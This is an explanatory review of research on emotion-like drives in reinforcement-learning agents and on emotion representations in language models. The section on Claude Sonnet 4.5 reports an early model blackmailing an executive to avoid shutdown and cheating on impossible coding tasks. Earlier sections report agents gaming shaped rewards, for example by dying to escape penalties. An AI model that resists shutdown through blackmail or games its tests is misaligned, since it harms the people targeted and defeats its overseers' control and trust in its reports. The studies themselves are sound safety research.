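### An agent with adjustable anxiety

Prasad's agent moves around a small grid, nine squares by nine in the main test. It sees a seven-by-seven patch of squares and can turn left, turn right or step forward. At every step the program calculates six appraisals between 0 and 1. Certainty, for example, is high when the agent strongly favors one of its three actions. Like the CoinRun agent, this one has a critic and an actor. Only the critic receives the six appraisals directly.

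The agent learns from a shaped reward:

r′ = r − Σ [w_low · (1 − ζ) + w_high · ζ] − effort cost + checking bonus + drug bonus − shock

Here *r* is the ordinary reward from the task, ζ is the value of an appraisal, and the sum runs over all six. The weights set how much the agent pays when an appraisal is low or high. Prasad turns on one term at a time, or makes the agent discount future rewards more steeply, to produce seven patterns of behavior: anxiety, mania, compulsive checking, depression, impulsivity, addiction and post-traumatic stress. The names are analogies, and only anxiety and mania work through an appraisal. For anxiety, the formula shrinks to

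r′ = r − w · (1 − coping potential)

In the test of anxiety, the agent can walk to either of two equally distant goals. One lies behind a corridor lined with lava, while the other has an open approach but is worth 15% as much. Ordinary agents chose the risky goal 73% of the time. As Prasad raised *w* through four values from 0.01 to 0.3, that share fell to 43%, 20%, 10% and 0%, although the agents still reached a goal.

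The first figure slightly overstates the penalty's effect, because agents with the appraisal-reading critic but no penalty already chose the risky goal at a rate of only 0.53. The fear also didn't make agents safer, since ordinary agents never died in this grid. The most anxious agents gave up 85% of the available reward to avoid a danger that agents without the drive could handle.

To test whether any penalty of this size would make an agent timid, Prasad kept the strongest penalty but corrupted the appraisal behind it in three ways: shuffling its values between situations, replacing them with random numbers, and penalizing a different appraisal. Agents with the true appraisal avoided the risky route every time and kept an average of 6.64 squares from threats, while those with corrupted versions avoided it at most 20% of the time and stayed only 3.0 to 3.5 squares away. This is good evidence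 that the agents' behavior followed the appraisal in the world where they trained.

It was harder to predict how the rewards would change behavior. Prasad first tried to produce compulsive checking by penalizing low certainty, presumably expecting doubtful agents to keep checking. The agents checked less, because certainty in this program means decisiveness and they could escape the penalty by committing to an action. Prasad then tried a bonus for returning to a checkpoint. Agents ignored the bonus when it was small and did nothing but return when it was large. Checking rose gradually only when the bonus halved with each return.

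This is a problem for forecasting an agent's behavior from appraisal theory. Even in a small grid, the formula for "certainty" produced the opposite of what the word would lead a reader to expect.

### When looking away counts as coping

Prasad's formula for coping potential is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

coping potential = 1 − (threats in view ÷ all threats)

Suppose there are four threats and the agent can see one of them. Its coping potential is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75, and at the strongest setting its penalty for that step is 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. If it turns until it sees no threats, its coping potential rises to 1.0 and the penalty drops to zero, even though the lava hasn't moved.

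This is an inference from the formula, and Prasad doesn't report agents that turned away from danger and stayed where they were. The anxious agents kept their distance from the lava, probably because they still had to walk to a goal and the safe goal was away from it. A threat that could follow the agent would be a better test, since turning around would then be much easier than escaping.

Oddly, an agent that faces one threat with nine more behind it also has a coping potential of 0.9, higher than when it faced one of four. The formula doesn't account for whether the agent could put out a fire, outrun a pursuer or call for help, though Scherer's version of coping potential covers that kind of power. Byrnes's imaginary agent that closes its eyes to avoid seeing spiders has the same problem, but it had to learn to do that. Here the problem is part of the definition, so better eyesight or more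 training wouldn't remove it.

### Fear that makes dying attractive

Prasad's anxious agents learned to avoid lava, but some agents forget the dangers they have learned to avoid. A deep Q-network, or DQN, estimates the future reward from each action and usually trains on its recent experience. Once it has learned to avoid a cliff, its recent experience no longer includes falls, so it forgets the danger and walks off the edge again. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) compares this to a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians periodically to remember to avoid them.

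They added a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability *F* that a catastrophe will happen within a certain number of steps. It keeps its examples of danger instead of letting them drop out of memory. The DQN then learns to match

target = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

where *Q* is its own estimate of future reward, *s′* the next situation and λ the strength of the fear.

In one test, an agent on a hill earned more reward the higher it stood but fell off if it went too far. Ordinary DQNs continued to die occasionally, while all the fearful agents stopped dying within 14 runs. In a second test, the agent balanced a pole on a cart. In the bad runs, the fear model detected danger only about five moves before the pole fell, too late to save it. Lipton and colleagues had to train the model to detect danger 20 moves ahead, and they suspect that a gradual increase from mild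 to severe fear also helped.

The fearful agents scored higher than ordinary ones in three Atari games. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the ordinary agent scored nothing in a few thousand attempts, while the fearful one improved quickly. In the submarine game Seaquest, the fearful agent earned more points but died about as often, so a designer who looked only at the score would have missed that fear had not reduced deaths. The researchers suggest that the agent may have found a way to exchange deaths for points.

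Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much fear can cost. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best possible agent spends at most a share ε of its time near danger, then

loss in average reward ≤ λ · ε

With λ = 0.5, the setting for the Atari games, and ε = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.01. If the agent moves to a job such as firefighting, where even a perfect agent spends 60% of its time near danger, the limit rises to 0.30. The guarantee is therefore weakest when an agent moves from a world where good behavior avoids danger to one where it requires approaching danger.

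A poorly designed fear can make an agent die sooner. In *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025) used a simulated sidewalk where the agent had to reach a goal, and where death ended the episode without any penalty. They trained a memory network on 38 examples of danger and 38 of safety so that the agent could learn fear without dying first.

When the fear responded to a single image of danger, episodes lasted an average of 61 steps, compared with 115 for agents without fear. The fear never switched off completely, so every step carried a penalty, and dying was the quickest way to end it. From the reported averages, the penalty works out at about 0.49 points per step. Two steps of fear would therefore have more than cancelled out 0.82, the best score any method in the comparison achieved by reaching the goal.

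Sanchez and colleagues got better results from a fear that responded to three-step sequences of approaching danger. Episodes lasted 108 to 135 steps, depending on how closely a sequence had to match to trigger the fear. These agents still almost never reached the goal, and their average task reward was at most 0.001. The researchers compare the version whose fear was triggered most easily to a person with an anxiety disorder. They advise against using the method in critical infrastructure, because a badly set threshold could lead to unexpected risk-taking.

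The same incentive might explain the results of Prasad's mania setting, which penalizes *high* coping potential, so the agent loses points when no threats are in view. At the strongest setting, agents died in 70% of episodes in one lava grid and in every episode in another. Prasad describes this as reckless threat-seeking, but an agent that plans ahead might also choose the lava because it loses fewer points that way. For example, suppose lava is three steps away, the goal is eight steps away and worth 1 point, and the agent loses 0.3 points per step. It would lose 0.9 points by walking into the lava and 1.4 by walking to the goal (2.4 for the steps, minus the 1-point reward).

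When Prasad made manic agents impulsive as well, they stopped dying. Prasad's explanation is that dying in lava takes several committed steps, which a short-sighted agent won't take. That explanation fits manic agents planning to escape the penalty at least as well as it fits recklessness, though the experiment can't distinguish between the two. Either way, a designer who tested the two settings separately might not have guessed that adding impulsivity would prevent the deaths that mania caused.

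### Curiosity and the noisy television

Curiosity is a useful comparison because researchers have tested it in many more environments than they have fear. The usual version rewards an agent for surprise, meaning for reaching situations it predicted badly. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it in 54 simulated environments with no other reward. In 75% of the Atari games, one type of curious agent scored more points than an agent that acted at random, although it was never rewarded for scoring.

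Curious agents also learned to stay alive. Death sent them back to the start of the game, which they had seen so often that it no longer surprised them. Their apparent self-preservation came from boredom with those familiar scenes, so a game that played a new and unpredictable animation after every death would have rewarded them for dying.

Burda and colleagues tested a well-known weakness of this drive in a nine-room maze. Agents rewarded only for reaching the final room never found it, while agents that also had a curiosity reward typically learned to reach it every time. When the researchers added a television that the agents could switch to a random channel, the curiosity-driven agents learned far more slowly, although some eventually reached the goal consistently.

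Suppose the television has eight equally likely channels and the agent's reward is its surprise in bits. Every button press gives the agent log₂ 8 = 3 bits of reward, even if it understands the television perfectly. A corridor it has learned to predict gives it no reward, so the agent is drawn to the television.

Researchers noticed this problem as early as 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). One later remedy was to ignore anything the agent can't affect, such as leaves blowing in the wind. This fails if the agent has a remote control for the television, because it can then affect what appears on the screen. An older remedy rewards the agent for reducing its prediction error. If its error in predicting a corridor falls from 10 to 6, it earns a reward of 4, but if its error on the television stays at 10, it earns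 nothing.

Hou, An and Du (2025) compared modern versions of both ideas in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*. They had agents drive a simulated car and measured what share of 100 combinations of position and speed each agent visited. In the noisy version of the task, one extra action froze the car and filled the agent's readings with random numbers.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
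| Surprise at things the agent can affect | 90.9% | 12.8% |
| Disagreement among several predictors | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% |

The most robust drive was clearly worse in the quiet world, so a team that tested only there would probably have picked a different one. Because Hou and colleagues trained separate agents in each world, their result shows how well a reward formula works in a world its inventor may not have had in mind. It does not show how a trained agent would perform if moved from one world to the other.

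The history of curiosity in artificial agents gives some support to the appraisal hypothesis. Surprise is a proxy for learning, and the curiosity drive became more robust when researchers measured something closer to learning itself. But they recognized the difference only after a failure. Appraisal theorists already list "novelty", but an engineer can't tell from that label whether random noise should count as new.

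### Agents coupled to each other's hunger

Fear and curiosity concern the agent itself, but in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) studied what makes an agent look after another one. Their work follows Man and Damasio's proposal to give machines vulnerable bodies. In the simplest of three worlds, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, one agent has food and can eat it or pass it to its partner, which has none. Both run low on energy at random, and the episode fails if either stays hungry for too long.

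The agent's reward is the reduction in its drive *D*, which measures how far its body is from a healthy state. The researchers compared four versions, with 20 runs of each. In the first, the agent knew and cared only about its own energy. In the second, it could also see its partner's energy. In the third, it couldn't see its partner's energy, but the partner's hunger became part of its own drive:

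D = D_own + 0.5 · D_partner

The fourth version combined sight with this coupling.

Agents that could see their partner's hunger but whose rewards didn't depend on it rarely shared food, just like agents that knew nothing about it. Agents whose rewards did depend on it kept both themselves and their partners fed. Those that couldn't see the hunger passed food constantly, whether or not the partner needed it, while those that could see it passed food mostly when the partner was hungry. The pattern was similar in the other two worlds, where agents had to carry food to a partner. These results suggest that appraising a partner's hunger makes sharing less wasteful, but only in agents that already have concern for the partner.

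Under this formula, if both agents are equally hungry and there is one piece of food, eating it reduces an agent's drive twice as much as passing it on, so an agent that looks one step ahead eats it. The agent would put its partner first only if the weight on the partner's hunger were above 1. Hinton wants AI to care more about people than about itself, which would also require a weight above 1.

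Under this reward, the agent loses exactly as much when its partner goes from fed to hungry as it gains by feeding the partner again, so it can't increase its total reward by repeatedly starving and rescuing the partner. This feature would be worth copying, because without it a nursery robot rewarded for every baby it calmed could gain more reward by waking babies up and calming them again.

Yoshida and Man trained new agents for each world and based the coupling directly on the partner's true state. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a more realistic setup, in which agents had to infer a partner's condition from its expressions. Helping developed as they got better at reading those expressions. Like the care-home robot that learned what need looks like from residents who cried, these agents could misread a partner who expresses hunger differently. Coupling gives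 an agent a reason to help but doesn't prevent this error.

### Changing something after training

A few experiments did change the conditions after the agent had learned:

| Experiment | World | What changed | Did learning continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad | Small grids, three actions | The disorder setting was off | Yes |
| Burda and colleagues | One video game | New levels | Yes |
| Man and colleagues | Images in ten classes | The labels | Yes |
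| Shkolnikov | A simulated dish with two possible food sources | A sensor, or the location of food | In some versions |

These worlds are tiny and contain no people. In three of the four experiments, the system also kept learning from correct feedback about the new conditions. The CoinRun agent, which ignored a coin that researchers had moved, did not get this further training, and neither would a robot that a company trained once and then sold.

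Prasad took agents trained at the strongest settings and continued their training with the setting either on or off. Mania, compulsive checking and addiction disappeared once the setting was off. For example, agents with the addiction setting had spent most of their time on a "drug" square, but now spent none there. But the anxious agents mostly kept avoiding the lava corridor, choosing the risky goal at a rate of only 0.20. Agents with the post-traumatic setting, which had received shocks on the short route to their goal, returned to that route at the same low rate after the shocks stopped.

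The behavior persisted after the drive was gone. Prasad explains that the safe route kept yielding reward, so the agents never went back to the other route and never learned that it no longer carried a penalty. A manic agent, in contrast, kept encountering evidence that it could do better.

This contrast rests on only five runs per setting in Prasad's study. The 95% interval around 0.20 is plus or minus 0.39, which is what one complete recovery and four complete failures would produce. The results also don't divide neatly between avoidance and reward, since impulsive agents failed to recover too, and depressed ones recovered only partly. A better predictor of recovery may be whether a habit keeps the agent away from the experience that would correct it.

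Psychologists treat phobias by exposing people gradually to what they fear, and Prasad tried something similar. A bonus for reaching the avoided route failed because the agents never went there to collect it. Prasad then penalized the safe route and slowly reduced the penalty to zero. Once the original rewards were back in place, anxious agents chose the risky goal at a rate of 0.93 (15 runs), and agents with the post-traumatic setting took the short route at a rate of 0.90 (10 runs).

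Removing an excessive fear from the reward may therefore not remove it from the agent. Adding the fear was much easier, as healthy agents began to show each of the seven patterns after a quarter of the usual training. The mechanism Prasad describes would make care easier to lose than avoidance, though none of these experiments tested this. If a company stopped rewarding a robot for helping but kept training it on speed, the first time the robot walked past someone, it would learn that not helping was faster.

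Prasad also tried three of the settings in a three-dimensional world seen through a camera. Depression and addiction appeared there too, but the anxiety setting made no difference because even ordinary agents always took the safe route. Prasad trained new agents in this world, so the results show that two of the reward terms work with a different kind of input, but not that a trained agent would keep its behavior if moved to a different world.

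Burda and colleagues trained curious agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and then moved them to other levels, still with curiosity as the only reward. On a new level in the same daytime colors, the agents had a strong head start over ones that began from scratch. On a level set at night, agents that measured surprise using features learned from the effects of their own actions kept a smaller head start, while agents that used random features lost theirs. Both used the same formula for curiosity, so whether the drive helped after the change depended on which features the agent used to measure surprise.

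Man and colleagues built a self-regulating image classifier that did well when they kept swapping the labels, but this was a narrower kind of change. They repeated the test 20 times and found the same pattern with pictures of clothing as with handwritten digits. They acknowledge, however, that the network never had to deal with an unfamiliar kind of image. It also received the correct label after every guess, whereas a care robot rarely gets such prompt feedback when it misjudges someone.

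*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers the clearest comparison between a system that keeps learning and one that has stopped. It simulates a bacterium-like body in a dish, steered by a controller that had only 20 parameters in the sensing tests. Controllers receive no reward, but each has a limited lifetime that runs down 20 times more slowly near food. When that lifetime expires, a mutated copy of a surviving controller takes over the body, so controllers that stay near food leave more descendants. This is closer to evolution than to reinforcement learning, but it raises the same question about a drive's lasting effects.

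In the first of three worlds, the controllers developed a constant backward push rather than the sensor-based steering Shkolnikov expected. The push slowed the body so much that its heading stopped changing, and together with a weak built-in guidance signal it kept the body just inside the feeding area. A controller without sensors could do equally well. Steering by hand-written rules would have worked better, but the backward push was easier to find through selection.

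Shkolnikov then made the guidance signal out of date, so the trick no longer worked well. Controllers now learned to use their food sensor and spent 68%, 74% and 86% of their time near food in three runs, compared with about 41% for the best constant push. Then he swapped left and right in the sensor. Controllers that had stopped evolving steered away from the food and spent less than 1% of their time near it. Populations that kept evolving also did very badly at first, but they learned the reversed signal and got back above 41% in all three runs.

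In another test, the food came from a source that had previously been useless. Evolving populations reached 80%, 54% and 72%, while frozen ones reached 43%, 17% and 20%. The old behavior often still worked after a change in motor strength or food size, so not every change required new learning.

Shkolnikov used only three runs per condition, and recovery depended on how the controllers mutated. When he fixed the size of the mutations instead of letting it evolve, one version stayed near zero in every run and another failed in one of three. He also ran 2,048 lineages at once and gave them 50 controller lifetimes to recover after each change. That much trial and error is acceptable for simulated bacteria but not for a robot learning which residents need help.

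Continued learning also helps only if the consequences still favor the right behavior. The reversed sensor gave false directions, but real food still prolonged a controller's life, so selection could correct the mistake. If something worthless had prolonged life, the same process would have taught the controllers to seek it. Shkolnikov warns that a larger system could likewise unlearn good behavior if breaking a constraint helped it to persist. A care robot that had stopped learning would keep misreading stoic residents, while one that kept learning from their silence could become steadily more confident that they were fine.

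## Whether language models' emotional displays rest on appraisal

Developers don't usually give a chatbot hand-written appraisal rules or a reward for being afraid, but it can still sound alarmed. Suppose a man looking after his father tells one, "The oxygen will last three hours, and the delivery will take two hours." The chatbot could reasonably reassure him. If he had swapped "two" and "three", he would have been describing an emergency. A chatbot that evaluates the situation would notice the difference, sound worried and tell him to call an ambulance. One that has only learned which words tend to go with which emotions couldn't distinguish the two messages, because they contain the same words.

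Language models' emotional displays probably rest partly on appraisal. For safety, it matters how much these displays depend on the situation and whether the same appraisal guides the models' actions. For example, a chatbot might express worry that a user's oxygen is running low but still order more by standard delivery, which could arrive too late.

### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's study of 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues published in April 2026. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes their method. Claude wrote short stories on 100 topics, each about a character feeling one of the 171 emotions, under instructions never to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym. For each emotion, the researchers then calculated

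v = average activation in that emotion's stories − average activation in the other emotions' stories

The researchers also removed the main directions in which neutral dialogues vary, so that the resulting emotion vector would reflect emotion rather than general features of text. They can measure this vector or use it to steer the model.

The vectors also responded to ordinary conversations. When a user asked about taking more Tylenol, the "afraid" vector rose and the "calm" vector fell as the dose increased from 500 to 16,000 milligrams, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. Little else in the question changed, so this is some of the study's best evidence that a vector can respond to what a situation means rather than to the general vocabulary used to describe it.

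To see whether the vectors affect behavior, the researchers used a scenario in which Claude works as a company's email assistant. The emails show that it is about to be shut down, and that the executive responsible is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. The "desperate" vector spiked while the model reasoned about what to do, and returned to normal when it went back to writing routine emails.

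Steering toward "desperate" raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to 0%. Goldenberg and Gross report that the researchers reached 72% by raising "desperate" while suppressing "calm", but Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, attributes the increase to "desperate" alone.

The increase shows that this internal state can cause blackmail. The drop to zero is more informative about appraisal, because it suggests that the state the emails produced on their own contributed to the blackmail in ordinary runs. But a strong push toward "calm" might instead prevent blackmail by making Claude more passive in general.

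Strengthening an emotion didn't always produce more of the same behavior. A moderate increase in "angry" also led to more blackmail, but a large one made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which gave away its leverage. That resembles what a furious person might do, rather than a calculating one.

In another test, Claude had to write code that met impossible requirements. Its "desperate" vector became more active as its attempts failed, and steering toward "desperate" made it cheat more often. In some of these steered runs, its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. When the researchers instead reduced "calm", the text filled with outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." The model's emotional display would therefore have revealed its state in the runs with reduced "calm", but not in the runs where its reasoning stayed methodical.

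### How far word associations go

The ban on naming emotions was supposed to ensure that the vectors captured concepts rather than words. Barenholtz points out that the ban leaves the surrounding vocabulary in place. In Anthropic's example of a story about desperation, a man is facing arrest, he has lost his job, and his wife has left him. The word "desperate" never appears, but many words that usually accompany it do.

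Barenholtz used static word vectors to test how much those words could explain. Each vector is a list of 300 numbers for one word, calculated from the words it tends to appear near. The vector for "sharp" is the same in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the vectors of its words, which ignores their order. No language model processed the story. This method would give the man's two messages about oxygen identical scores.

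Anthropic's original stories weren't available, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which another model, Qwen2.5-7B, had written from the same instructions. The test stories covered topics that had not been used to build the emotion directions. The averages separated each emotion from the others with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUC is the chance that a random story about the emotion scores higher than a random story about a different one, so guessing would give 0.5. When choosing among the 12 emotions, the method was right 41 to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for a random guess.

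Even directions built only from the names of the emotions, rather than stories, picked the right emotion 28 to 33% of the time. The method also worked on human-written Reddit comments. Removing every comment that contained an emotion word or synonym lowered the AUC by only about 0.01, so most of the signal came from other words.

This result weakens the evidence from decoding, or reading an emotion from a model's activations. If averaged word vectors already contain much of that information, a model could pass a decoding test by tracking vocabulary, without evaluating anything. The result doesn't show that Claude works this way. Barenholtz had no scores for Claude on the same stories, and language models did better than the averaged vectors on a similar test with sentences about pain.

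The objection doesn't apply to the steering results. Decoding measures what someone could learn from the activations, while steering changes the activations and measures what the model does next. Static word vectors don't produce behavior, so they can't explain why steering raised the blackmail rate to 72%. Barenholtz accepts this and also excludes cases like the Tylenol question, where one quantity varies and the wording hardly changes.

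*Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) identifies a different weakness in steering. Human writing already contains the relations among fear, anger and shame, and a model uses them to predict text. Steering toward "desperate" might therefore make Claude continue the scenario the way stories about desperate people usually continue. Claude would blackmail the executive either way, but predicting when it will do so requires knowing whether desperation follows from a real lack of options or from emails that read like a thriller.

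### Steering in much smaller models

Jeong tried a similar method on nine small models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering moved all nine in the expected direction. A separate program that classifies emotion in text detected the intended change in 37 of 40 scenarios.

Jeong gave GPT-2, the smallest of the nine models, an aggressive scenario and steered it toward "calm". When Jeong doubled the steering strength from 0.01 to 0.02, the classifier's probability of anger dropped from 0.945 to 0.041.

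GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, and few people would trust it to work out whether the oxygen will arrive in time. If researchers can steer its emotional tone anyway, successful steering is weaker evidence of appraisal, because it doesn't require a model to evaluate situations well. The Claude results show more because steering changed a choice with consequences, at least within the scenario.

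Jeong also found that opposite emotions weren't cleanly separated. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point the same way and −1 that they point in opposite directions, "happy" and "sad" scored 0.32 in one model. Adding the "happy" vector to that model would therefore move it slightly toward "sad" too. Unrelated factual sentences scored 0.81 in the same model, so the 0.32 partly reflects how such models arrange everything they represent. Jeong thinks this may hide a weak contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions.

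Steering also made one of the Qwen models produce Chinese words with related meanings. This fits the idea that emotion vectors work partly by making certain vocabulary more likely, although it doesn't rule out a deeper effect.

### Whether the representations do an emotion's work

Goldenberg and Gross think emotions mainly serve to interpret a situation and to reorganize how a person responds to it. They find partial support for the first function in Claude, because its representations track the emotional significance of a conversation. But they object to treating a consistent vector for each emotion as evidence of an emotional state. Like the constructionists, they think human emotions have no fixed signature in the brain, so a fixed "fear" vector looks to them more like the learned meaning of the word.

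This objection seems weaker than their other one. In appraisal theory, reactions to the same event vary, but fear doesn't have to look different inside each person who feels it. A single "afraid" vector would be compatible with flexible appraisal if it activated for the right reasons, as it seems to have done in the Tylenol example.

Their other objection is that Claude's representations don't reorganize its attention or motivation as a human emotion would. Fear also speeds up a person's decisions, whereas Claude produces each token (a word or part of a word) through computations with a fixed structure.

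Although a language model's structure is fixed, it recalculates for each token how much weight to give the earlier ones, so an emotion vector could in principle make it give more weight to signs of danger. The vector could also lengthen or shorten the model's reasoning before it acts. Researchers could measure both effects, but Goldenberg and Gross note that the Anthropic study focused on Claude's output.

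The objection also matters for safety. A person frightened by one noise in a dark house starts listening for others. An agent whose fear affected only its next sentence would be no more likely to notice a second hazard, yet designers would build in fear largely to help the agent notice hazards that nobody listed. Goldenberg and Gross say they would accept that a model had emotions if its representations caused sustained changes across several kinds of processing. They don't require a body, since they already attribute emotions to groups of people.

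Zare reaches a more graded verdict by borrowing four standards that philosophers proposed for deciding whether a language model has beliefs:

| Standard | What it asks of an emotion representation | Zare's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Does changing it change behavior? | Strong evidence, from steering |
| Coherence | Do related emotions have related representations, and does rewording leave them alone? | Partial, because rewording lacks systematic tests |
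| Uniformity | Does one way of reading it work across subjects? | Not established |
| Accuracy | Is it correct? | No direct equivalent |

Steering with emotion vectors changes behavior, which is strong evidence that the model uses them, but only in a weak sense. Zare notes that nobody has shown the coordinated effect on appraisal, attention, memory and readiness to act that one would expect of an emotion. The vectors work for different speakers and in both stories and conversations, but they may not work uniformly across domains such as medicine, law and plumbing.

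Zare thinks emotions have no direct equivalent of accuracy because fear can't be true or false, only appropriate or inappropriate, and deciding which requires a moral standard. Appraisal theory can fill part of this gap. It is a matter of fact whether the oxygen will run out before the delivery arrives, and more or less a matter of fact whether the man can do anything about it. A model's fear can therefore rest on a correct or incorrect estimate, even if its concern for the father can't be checked the same way.

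### Changing the appraisal in a prompt

A more direct way to test for appraisal is to change one appraisal variable in a prompt and see what else changes. *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory* (Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella, 2023) does this with a clinical questionnaire about 18 stressful situations that unfold in stages. In half of them, such as criticism from colleagues, people usually feel they have some control and things may improve. The other half involve a loss, such as a close friend moving away, where people feel they have less control.

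The researchers tested three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, and compared their answers with those 100 adults had given earlier. The models' answers often matched people's as a situation developed. For example, GPT-4 rated its control lower as things got worse. But it rated its control about the same in both kinds of situation, and all three models rated their control lower than people did. When asked how important it was to stay calm and composed, ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave the highest rating every time. The researchers suspect this answer came from the models' training. If so, it had little to do with the situation.

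GPT-4's answers also depended on the prompt. In the controllable situations, it reported less control as the trouble grew when it answered the questions one at a time, but more when it answered them in a batch. None of the eight prompts the researchers tried produced the human pattern both for control and for whether things might change.

In *Is GPT a Computational Model of Emotion?*, Tak and Gratch (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine the coin-flipping game that EMA's researchers had used. They varied who was ahead and how much money was at stake. Both models had trouble predicting how strong people's emotions would be, and neither predicted how much people would come to care about winning as the game went on.

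The models also misjudged the chance of winning games that were already over. Tak and Gratch therefore added a request not to give noncommittal answers and, for finished games, a reminder that the game had ended. GPT-4's predictions of how much people cared about winning then improved considerably. But the effect of the stakes on its hope, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.19 to 0.02. The game and the money were the same, so an appraisal of them shouldn't have changed that much.

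These models are from 2023, and newer ones do better, though they still have trouble with blame. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* tested four models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, on 432 short stories in which two people choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. The models chose the emotion that appraisal theory predicts 52 to 58% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing among six options. Some, such as Gemma, rated anger highly whenever a story described the situation as unfair, regardless of the outcome. This looks like a learned link between "unfair" and "angry" that the rest of the story did little to change.

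*CAREBench* is the most demanding of these tests. People described emotional events from their own lives and explained how they had appraised them. Other people read these stories and gave their own appraisals. The researchers picked cases where writer and reader disagreed, for example about how much control the writer had. They gave a model the story with the writer's explanation, then replaced that explanation with a reader's and checked whether the model's answers changed in line with the difference between the human ratings.

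When the explanation was swapped, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 generally changed their predictions to match. Two other models predicted negative emotions about as well as human readers did but responded much less to the swap, which suggests that they relied more on word associations. EmoLLaMA, a model trained specifically on emotional text, hardly responded at all. Comparing only how often the models named the right negative emotions would have missed most of these differences. However, a new explanation also brings new words, so responding well to the swap doesn't completely rule out reliance on word associations.

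The models also did worse when they had to appraise the event themselves. The writer's explanation helped every model predict the writer's appraisals. When the models used their own explanations, most predicted those appraisals less well, and GPT-5.2's score for identifying negative emotions fell by about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to exaggerate the emotion in their explanations, which may have misled them.

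### Changing an appraisal inside the model

In a prompt, an appraisal always comes with particular words. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by changing appraisals in the activations of Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta. They used thousands of short descriptions that people had written of their own experiences, with ratings for 23 appraisals, and found a direction in the activations for each one. After removing the part that overlapped with other appraisals, they added what remained:

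new activation = old activation + β · z

Here *z* is the direction for one appraisal, scaled to a length of 1, and β sets how strongly to push along it. With the wording of the descriptions unchanged, increasing the appraisal that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and decreasing it produced more "guilt". Increasing pleasantness led to more joy and pride. Appraisal theory predicts these changes.

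The changes worked in a middle layer of the network. In earlier layers they produced implausible emotions, and in later ones they had no effect. This would make sense if the model first computes features such as responsibility and then uses them to choose an emotion. Tak and colleagues caution, however, that the appraisals might only be correlated with the emotions, or that the emotions might influence the appraisals. They also studied only descriptions for which the model named the same emotion as the description's writer.

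This comes close to the test proposed earlier for the care-home robot, in which an engineer sets the robot's estimate of need by hand and watches whether it turns around. But Llama only had to name an emotion. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers changed an emotion and watched what Claude did, but they didn't set an appraisal, such as Claude's estimate of its control over the shutdown. Each experiment tests only part of the link from appraisal to action, and the two models are very different.

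A single experiment could test the whole route from appraisal to the "desperate" vector to blackmail. Researchers could run two versions of the blackmail scenario that differ only in whether Claude can appeal against the shutdown. If Claude appraises its options, the chance to appeal should lower both the activation of the "desperate" vector and the rate of blackmail. Steering the activation back up should then bring back some of the blackmail, even though Claude can still appeal.

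### What this implies for unfamiliar situations

Models may look best at appraisal when a situation clearly suggests one emotion and so requires little appraisal. *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* used 200 stories, each of which psychologists had designed to suggest one of twenty emotions. Correlations between GPT-4's average ratings of ten appraisals and people's ranged from 0.53 to 0.95. A simple program could identify the intended emotion from GPT-4's ratings 94.5% of the time, but only 45.8% of the time from people's.

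This result doesn't show that GPT-4 appraises better than people do, because its ratings came from repeated runs of one model and so varied less than ratings from many different people. GPT-4 may also have recognized a typical story about an emotion such as jealousy and filled in appraisals to match. The researchers found that its ratings matched much less closely what people said about events in their own lives, although any outsider reading those accounts would also be at a disadvantage. If models rely heavily on recognizing typical stories, their appraisals should become less reliable when a situation doesn't resemble one.

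The Tylenol result has the same limitation, because Claude has presumably read a lot about Tylenol overdoses. A harder test would use an invented drug and state its maximum safe dose. A patient who has taken 60 milligrams should cause alarm if the limit is 40, but not if it is 400. If the "afraid" vector's activation depended on how the dose compared with the limit for many invented drugs, word associations would be a much less plausible explanation.

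The errors may also be worst in the judgments that need the most thought in an unfamiliar situation. In *CAREBench*, models had the most difficulty with accountability, control and certainty, and did relatively well on relevance. A model in a new situation might therefore notice that something important is happening but misjudge whether it can do anything about it. If it underestimated its control over its own problems, as the older models did with the questionnaire, it might become "desperate" while it still had safe options. That would be dangerous in a model that cheats or blackmails more when desperate. However, nobody has tested whether models judge their own situations the way they judge those in a questionnaire.

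Zare suggests a way to study how an agent responds to its own situation. Researchers could compare how it behaves when its tool calls are really limited with how it behaves when a prompt only describes a limit. If running out of calls changes the agent's planning in a way that the description doesn't, its response depends on more than language about scarcity.

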